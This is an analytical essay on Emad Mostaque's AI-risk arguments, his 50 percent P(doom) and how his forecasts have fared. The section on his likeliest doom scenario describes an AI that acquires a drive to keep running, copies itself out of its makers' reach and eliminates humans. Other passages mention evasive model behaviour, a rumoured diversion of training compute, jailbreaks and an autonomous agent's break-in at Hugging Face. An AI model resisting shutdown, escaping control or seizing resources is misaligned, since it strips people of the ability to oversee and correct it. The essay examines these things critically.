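All this work protects the order of the payments, so that nobody can spend the same coin twice. It doesn't protect a user whose key is stolen, because the thief can empty the wallet without owning any mining computers. The defense works only because every Bitcoin user follows the same rule about which chain to accept, so an attacker has to outpace the other miners. An AI trying to shut down a power grid or deceive a minister wouldn't have to do that. Shapira made this objection when he asked why the AI couldn't simply think, "I just know how to take over the world".

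The analogy doesn't even fit Mostaque's own ledger. He replaced Bitcoin's puzzles with a vote among the champions, and writes in the whitepaper that "no proof-of-work exists". An attacker would need to steal or buy enough votes, and extra computers wouldn't help much.

Perhaps he means something looser. He asked Shapira which was more robust, a "human colossus" of people and AIs or a single AI that copies itself. Millions of varied agents, each looking out for its owner, could well catch fraud and fix insecure software, which would help against ordinary attackers. Against a superintelligence, this defence depends on computing power giving the defenders a large advantage, and Mostaque doesn't think it does. Earlier in the same interview, he said that the world already has all the computing it needs to build superintelligence, and that the energy needed for genius is "absolutely minimal". If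 so, a clever enough attacker could threaten the network with much less computing power. The agents might also be less varied than he hopes, since those adapted from the same few base models would share their weaknesses.

Mostaque more or less conceded the point when Shapira pressed him. He said an AI trained openly on morality might reach superintelligence first, but that "there's not much you can do" about a rogue AI from elsewhere. He also accepted that his own AI could go rogue, though he thought transparency made that less likely.

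### Other ways it might help

Open models can help defenders without any of the new institutions. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that safety filters on commercial models blocked the company's attempts to analyze the attack, so it used an open-weight model on its own computers instead. The company added that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The example supports publishing weights, which Mostaque was already doing in 2022, but it has no bearing on coins or citizen ownership.

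He also thinks better data would make AI safer. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a small amount of bad training data can produce very strange behavior, and he wants companies to disclose their data as food makers disclose ingredients. His datasets would record the ethics and culture of different societies, and the big labs could train on them too. Disclosure would help outside researchers trace a fault to its cause. The ethical datasets seem less promising, because a model can describe a moral code and still not act on it. Mostaque agreed with Shapira that general-purpose models already have enough data, and argued for special datasets mainly in fields like medicine and teaching.

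Mostaque also hopes that buying power might influence the labs. He wants the state champions to be among the biggest customers of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models they would pass on to citizens through an assistant the citizens own. "Then that can maybe impact the way that they behave a bit," he told Shapira. "Who knows?" A large customer can make demands, especially if it can switch to an open model, but it also pays for the next round of training. The plan began as a way to beat centralized AI, yet it would give the centralized companies some of their largest contracts, and they would still own the models behind the assistants.

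### His own estimate

Mostaque puts his P(doom) at 50 percent. When Shapira asked what it would be if everybody loved the plan and joined in, Mostaque said it would be lower, but that it was "tough to see it go below thirty, forty percent".

Even with full adoption, Mostaque expects his plan to lower the risk from 50 percent to 40 or 30 percent at most. That is a cut of 10 or 20 points, or one fifth to two fifths of the risk. If the plan had a one in ten chance of full adoption and had no effect otherwise, it would cut the expected risk by one to two points.

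Even one point would matter a great deal if the estimate were reliable, given what is at stake. But the estimate is a founder's guess about his own project, and his Bitcoin argument for it doesn't work. The more believable benefits, such as open models for defenders and public training data, don't need a new currency.

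## What does he say about the danger and timing of AI, and how have his forecasts fared?

Mostaque puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 50 percent. His arguments are good reasons to worry, but they don't justify that specific number, and he admits that nobody can really calculate it. His forecasts about money and jobs are easier to check. He was right about how much companies would invest in AI and wrong about how soon it would replace programmers in India. Most of his boldest forecasts are for 2027 and 2028.

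### From "a bit boring" to a coin toss

When the BBC asked Mostaque about the worst case in May 2023, he said that AI "proliferates and basically it controls humanity", since a million copies could be at work at once. *A.I. ‘controls humanity’ in the worst-case scenario* (Mollman, 2023) also quotes what he really expected, which was much milder and resembled the film *Her*, whose AI companions outgrow people and leave. Humans would be "a bit boring", and the AI would say goodbye. "But I could be wrong," he added.

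Mostaque's earliest dated statement of the 50 percent figure seems to be a post on X from 4 December 2024: "My P(doom) is 50%". He later told Shapira that he had reached the figure "a couple of years ago", which would be early 2024, and that he left Stability AI because of it.

He gave the same number to Shapira in about April 2026, to the podcast /brainpower in May (*The Founder of Intelligent Internet (ii.inc) has a 50% P(Doom)*, 2026), and to the podcast Beyond Tomorrow in July (*AI Will END Democracy, And We Aren’t Going To Stop it*, 2026). He repeated it after the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, in a joint interview with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence. The physicist Brian Keating hosted the interview, *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*, on Into the Impossible.

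It is odd that Mostaque's P(doom) estimate hasn't changed. He told Keating he would be reassured if AIs became more ethical when left to themselves, but that over the past year he had seen "somewhat the opposite". If so, his estimate should have gone up, unless some good news offset this. He also said to treat P(doom) "more as a conversation starter than anything", a shorthand for how worried he is.

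Many researchers give lower estimates that are still alarming. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that September, when millions of people learned that leading researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent or sometimes far more. Mostaque likes to compare such figures to Russian roulette, where the odds of dying are one in six. His case for taking the danger seriously would still hold if his own estimate were three times too high.

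### An AI that wants no rivals

Shapira asked him for the single most likely way it could happen. His answer goes roughly like this:

1. A company builds a very capable AI for some ordinary purpose.
2. The AI develops a drive to keep running.
3. It copies itself onto other computers, where its makers can't reach it.
4. People could still shut it down or build a rival, so it gets rid of them.

For the second step, he cites the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its models, in which he sees more evasive behavior as the models get more capable. He also mentioned a story that an AI at Alibaba had diverted computing power during training to mine cryptocurrency, though he added, "I don't know if that's true or not." A smaller example was a GPT model that started calculating one plus one in the background because its developers had rewarded it for using a calculator. This shows that training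 can instill an unwanted habit, but such a habit is very different from a plan to kill everyone.

The last step has a practical problem, because an AI that removes all the humans needs something else to run the power stations and repair the computers. The robots in Mostaque's favorite short version, "a billion robots and a bad firmware upgrade", would do that work, but there won't be a billion of them soon. He told Shapira that factories might reach 100 million robots a year "in a few years", and at that rate a billion would take another decade. In July he put current production of humanoid robots at about 20,000 a year.

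His other main argument is that a model can still behave badly after it has been trained to be polite. A language model learns to imitate every kind of person who appears in its training text, so a user can ask it to play Hitler or Mother Teresa. Developers then make it polite by training it on human ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), but Mostaque thinks the other characters are still there "under an RLHF veneer". As evidence, he cites a pseudonymous user called Pliny the Liberator, who gets past new models' safeguards, usually within hours. Mostaque said he might lower his P(doom) if a model's safeguards ever held.

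Those jailbreaks are good evidence that people will be able to misuse AI, but weaker evidence for his main scenario, in which the AI turns on people without anyone asking it to.

### Do two outcomes make even odds?

Mostaque told Shapira that the outcomes are "very binary" and that he doesn't think "there's much in between" doom and utopia. He told Beyond Tomorrow that it was a coin toss. But two possible outcomes need not be equally likely. A house will either burn down this year or not, and no insurer sets premiums as if the chance were one half. We can give a coin even odds because its two sides are nearly identical and because anyone can toss it a thousand times and count the results.

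Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* uses the same coin to explain objective probability, which is how often something happens over many repetitions. Nobody can repeat the arrival of superintelligence, so Mostaque's 50 percent can only be a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly he believes it. Such a belief can still be reasonable, but only if there are reasons to choose 50 percent over 20 or 80.

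Splitting the odds evenly also depends on how you list the outcomes. If AI ruling over living humans is added as a third outcome, an even split puts the chance of extinction at only one in three. That third outcome was his worst case in 2023, and he still expects something close to it, even though he sees little between doom and utopia. He told Beyond Tomorrow that AI would run every country within 30 to 40 years and that democracy was in its "final decade or two". He also told Shapira that if humanity does survive, "the economy is screwed".

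Shapira divides the question in a more useful way. He asks first whether anyone will build an AI that can kill everybody, and then whether it will. Mostaque called the first "definite", so all the uncertainty in his 50 percent estimate is in the second question, where his evidence is a mixture of jailbreaks, evasive behavior and rumor. He also gave Shapira no date for the estimate, and a 50 percent chance over ten years is a much stronger claim than the same chance over two centuries.

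### Would he still support a pause?

Mostaque signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and he would now like a pause more than ever. When Keating offered him two imaginary buttons, one to halt all frontier training for good and one to publish the weights of every frontier model, he said, "I'd definitely pause all Frontier training forever."

Shapira asked Mostaque about a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. It wants an international treaty that would give governments an "off button" for AI development, to use now or later. Mostaque thought such a treaty would be valuable but was "probably too late". He said "no one's gonna do it" because states see AI as a weapon they must have first. A nuclear bomb needs a supply chain, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone can copy. He thinks security at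 the labs is so poor that we should assume North Korea, China and Russia already have the weights of frontier models.

He also gave Keating a more technical reason. Today's frontier models, he said, fall below the threshold of 10²⁷ operations "that we talked about years ago", so a limit on training compute would no longer cover the dangerous ones. The pause letter set its threshold far lower, at the level of GPT-4, which took roughly a fiftieth as many operations to train.

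Yampolskiy made the best reply in the same conversation. In a normal arms race the winner gains something, so each side keeps going for fear that the other will win. But the winner gains nothing if its own machine kills it. "You lose your life, you lose your trillions of dollars," he said. He argued that people could keep perhaps 90 percent of the benefits by building narrow systems, such as one that only folds proteins. On this view, states race because they think they could control the result, and governments can change their minds about that. Mostaque partly agrees. He said hubris leads each developer to assume its own AI won't be the dangerous one. When Keating objected that global regulation had never happened, Mostaque brought up the rules on bioweapons and nuclear proliferation.

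A treaty could still be useful even if it came late. *AI risk timelines 10% chance by year X should be the headline* argues that governments should treat the year in which AGI becomes 10 percent likely as their deadline, because waiting for even odds is far too risky. By that reasoning, short timelines make a treaty more urgent. Suppose a treaty had only a one in ten chance of succeeding, but would cut the risk from 50 to 10 percent if it succeeded. It would lower the expected risk by four percentage points, more than Mostaque's network would at the same odds.

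Copied weights are a smaller obstacle to a treaty than Mostaque suggests, because a thief gets only the current model. The amount of computing power needed to train the next model matters more. If training takes a giant data center, inspectors can find the site. If Mostaque is right that the world already has enough computing power for superintelligence, inspectors would have to watch far more machines, and a treaty might not hold. He is not entirely consistent, since he also told Keating that the largest training runs are a danger that governments could regulate, and that someone should try persuading investors like SoftBank to stop funding them.

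### *The Last Economy* and the thousand days

Mostaque's book *The Last Economy*, published in summer 2025, is mostly about what happens if AI doesn't kill everyone. People earn a living because others need their work and it is scarce. An AI doctor that costs a thousandth as much as a human one would greatly benefit patients but severely reduce doctors' incomes. After earlier upheavals, workers moved into new jobs, but this time, he told Shapira, "there is nowhere to retrain to".

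The book tries to rebuild economics without assuming that humans do most of the producing. Its "intelligence theory" holds that firms, animals and societies last longest when their internal picture of the world is accurate and cheap to maintain. Three things count against them: wrong predictions, the effort of thinking and the cost of learning. Mostaque measures the gap between picture and reality with a formula from machine learning, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

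D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P(x) is how often something actually happens and Q(x) is the frequency the model predicts. The total is zero when the two match everywhere and grows as they diverge. Training a generative model reduces this kind of gap, which is why he thinks the same mathematics should describe an economy.

But the formula doesn't include time, so his best-known forecast, that society has about a thousand days to prepare, can't come from it. That forecast seems to rest on how fast capable AI is getting cheap. On The Cognitive Revolution in September 2025, he was excited about a day-old Alibaba model that could run on an ordinary computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and, he said, beat much larger models on a very hard exam.

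A thousand days from that interview end in mid-June 2028. When Shapira spoke to him in about April 2026, the count was down to 800, which gives nearly the same date. But in July Mostaque told Beyond Tomorrow it was "a thousand days for your job to be economically irrelevant", which would move the end to April 2029. Keating later recalled that his previous conversation with Mostaque, over 100 days earlier, was called something like "800 Days to Go" or "740 Days to Go", so the original count was still running. July's thousand was probably a slogan, not a new deadline. The meaning of the count has changed more than its end date. In 2025 the thousand days were the time left to find answers, and by July 2026 they were the time until people's work loses its value.

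### How the forecasts stand

Several of his most quoted forecasts come from a call with analysts at the bank UBS in July 2023. The Decoder reported that he described AI as a potential "$1 trillion investment opportunity" and also as potentially the "biggest bubble of all time". The first forecast has come true, at least in terms of the money being invested. Tom's Hardware (2026) puts the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at about $410 billion in 2025, and the 2026 plans that Fortune lists in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* come to as much as $740 billion. Together that is about $1.15 trillion over two years, though not all of it is for AI. The bubble forecast could also prove right if investors don't get their money back.

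Fox Business' *AI will replace outsourced coders in India in 2 years* reports that he said on the same call that India's outsourced coders "up to level three" would "be gone in the next year or two". Teo's *most outsourced coders in India will be out of a job* puts the number of coders in the country at the time at about five million. The deadline passed in July 2025, and by Mostaque's later account the forecast failed. He told Shapira that AI became properly competent only in December 2025, and that Indian outsourcing firms might do well out of it. His forecast for France, where he said "you'll never fire a developer", has fared better. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) reports less permanent hiring of young people in exposed occupations but no discernible fall in total headcount.

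| Forecast | Said | Due | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a $1 trillion investment opportunity | July 2023, The Decoder | "Long term" | **Came true**, as money invested |
| India's outsourced coders gone, up to level three | July 2023, Fox Business | July 2025 | **Failed** |
| A medical AI better than any doctor, on any smartphone | September 2025, The Cognitive Revolution | End of 2026 | **Almost due**; his company's published results fall well short |
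| Big training runs have about a year left | April 2026, Shapira | April 2027 | **Not yet due**; spending points the other way |
| The price of a given level of AI falls 100-fold | May 2026, /brainpower | May 2027 | **Not yet due** |
| AI does any keyboard job better, for about $10 a month | April 2026, Shapira | April 2027 to April 2028 | **Not yet due**; fast progress |
| US unemployment of at least 6.4 percent | April 2026, Shapira | April 2028 | **Not yet due** |
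| No programmers in five years | 2023 | 2028 | **Not yet due** |
| A thousand days | September 2025, The Cognitive Revolution | June 2028 | **Not yet due**; meaning has shifted |
| AI is the biggest bubble of all time | July 2023, The Decoder | None | **Too vague**; no date or size |
| AGI in three to four years | July 2026, Beyond Tomorrow | 2029 to 2030 | **Too vague**; he later said it was already here |
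| Superintelligence needs no more computing power | April 2026, Shapira | None | **Too vague**; only success could settle it |

The forecast about keyboard jobs looks much better than it would have a year ago. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The model still fails on more than half the projects, and the index doesn't test the price he forecast, $10 a month, but if the trend continues, he could well be right about AI's ability by 2028.

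Jobs may disappear more slowly than AI learns to do them. Mostaque expects companies to stop hiring graduates first and to fire people only after a shock. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found something like this in the United States, where employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers, though their title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Shapira lost a $200 bet on an unemployment spike that he predicted in 2023. When he suggested 13 percent unemployment this time, Mostaque wouldn't give a figure and said that the US government would do everything it could to prevent it. Mostaque's timing has also slipped a little, from saying in April 2026 that the economic disruption was "here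 this year" to saying "next year" in the later conversation with Keating.

His forecasts about computing power are doing less well. He told Shapira that the current trillion-dollar build was enough, yet the four big companies plan to spend about 80 percent more in 2026 than in 2025. Some of that pays for running models, not training them, so it doesn't quite refute him. He also predicted that the solution to Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about fluid flow, would be "ridiculously simple", and dismissed the massive simulations Google DeepMind was using to look for it. OpenAI published a solution in September 2026. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, or roughly a century of agent time. That fits badly with his idea that genius takes hardly any energy. But the agents ran on existing computers, which gives some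 support to his more worrying claim that the world may not need to build any more.
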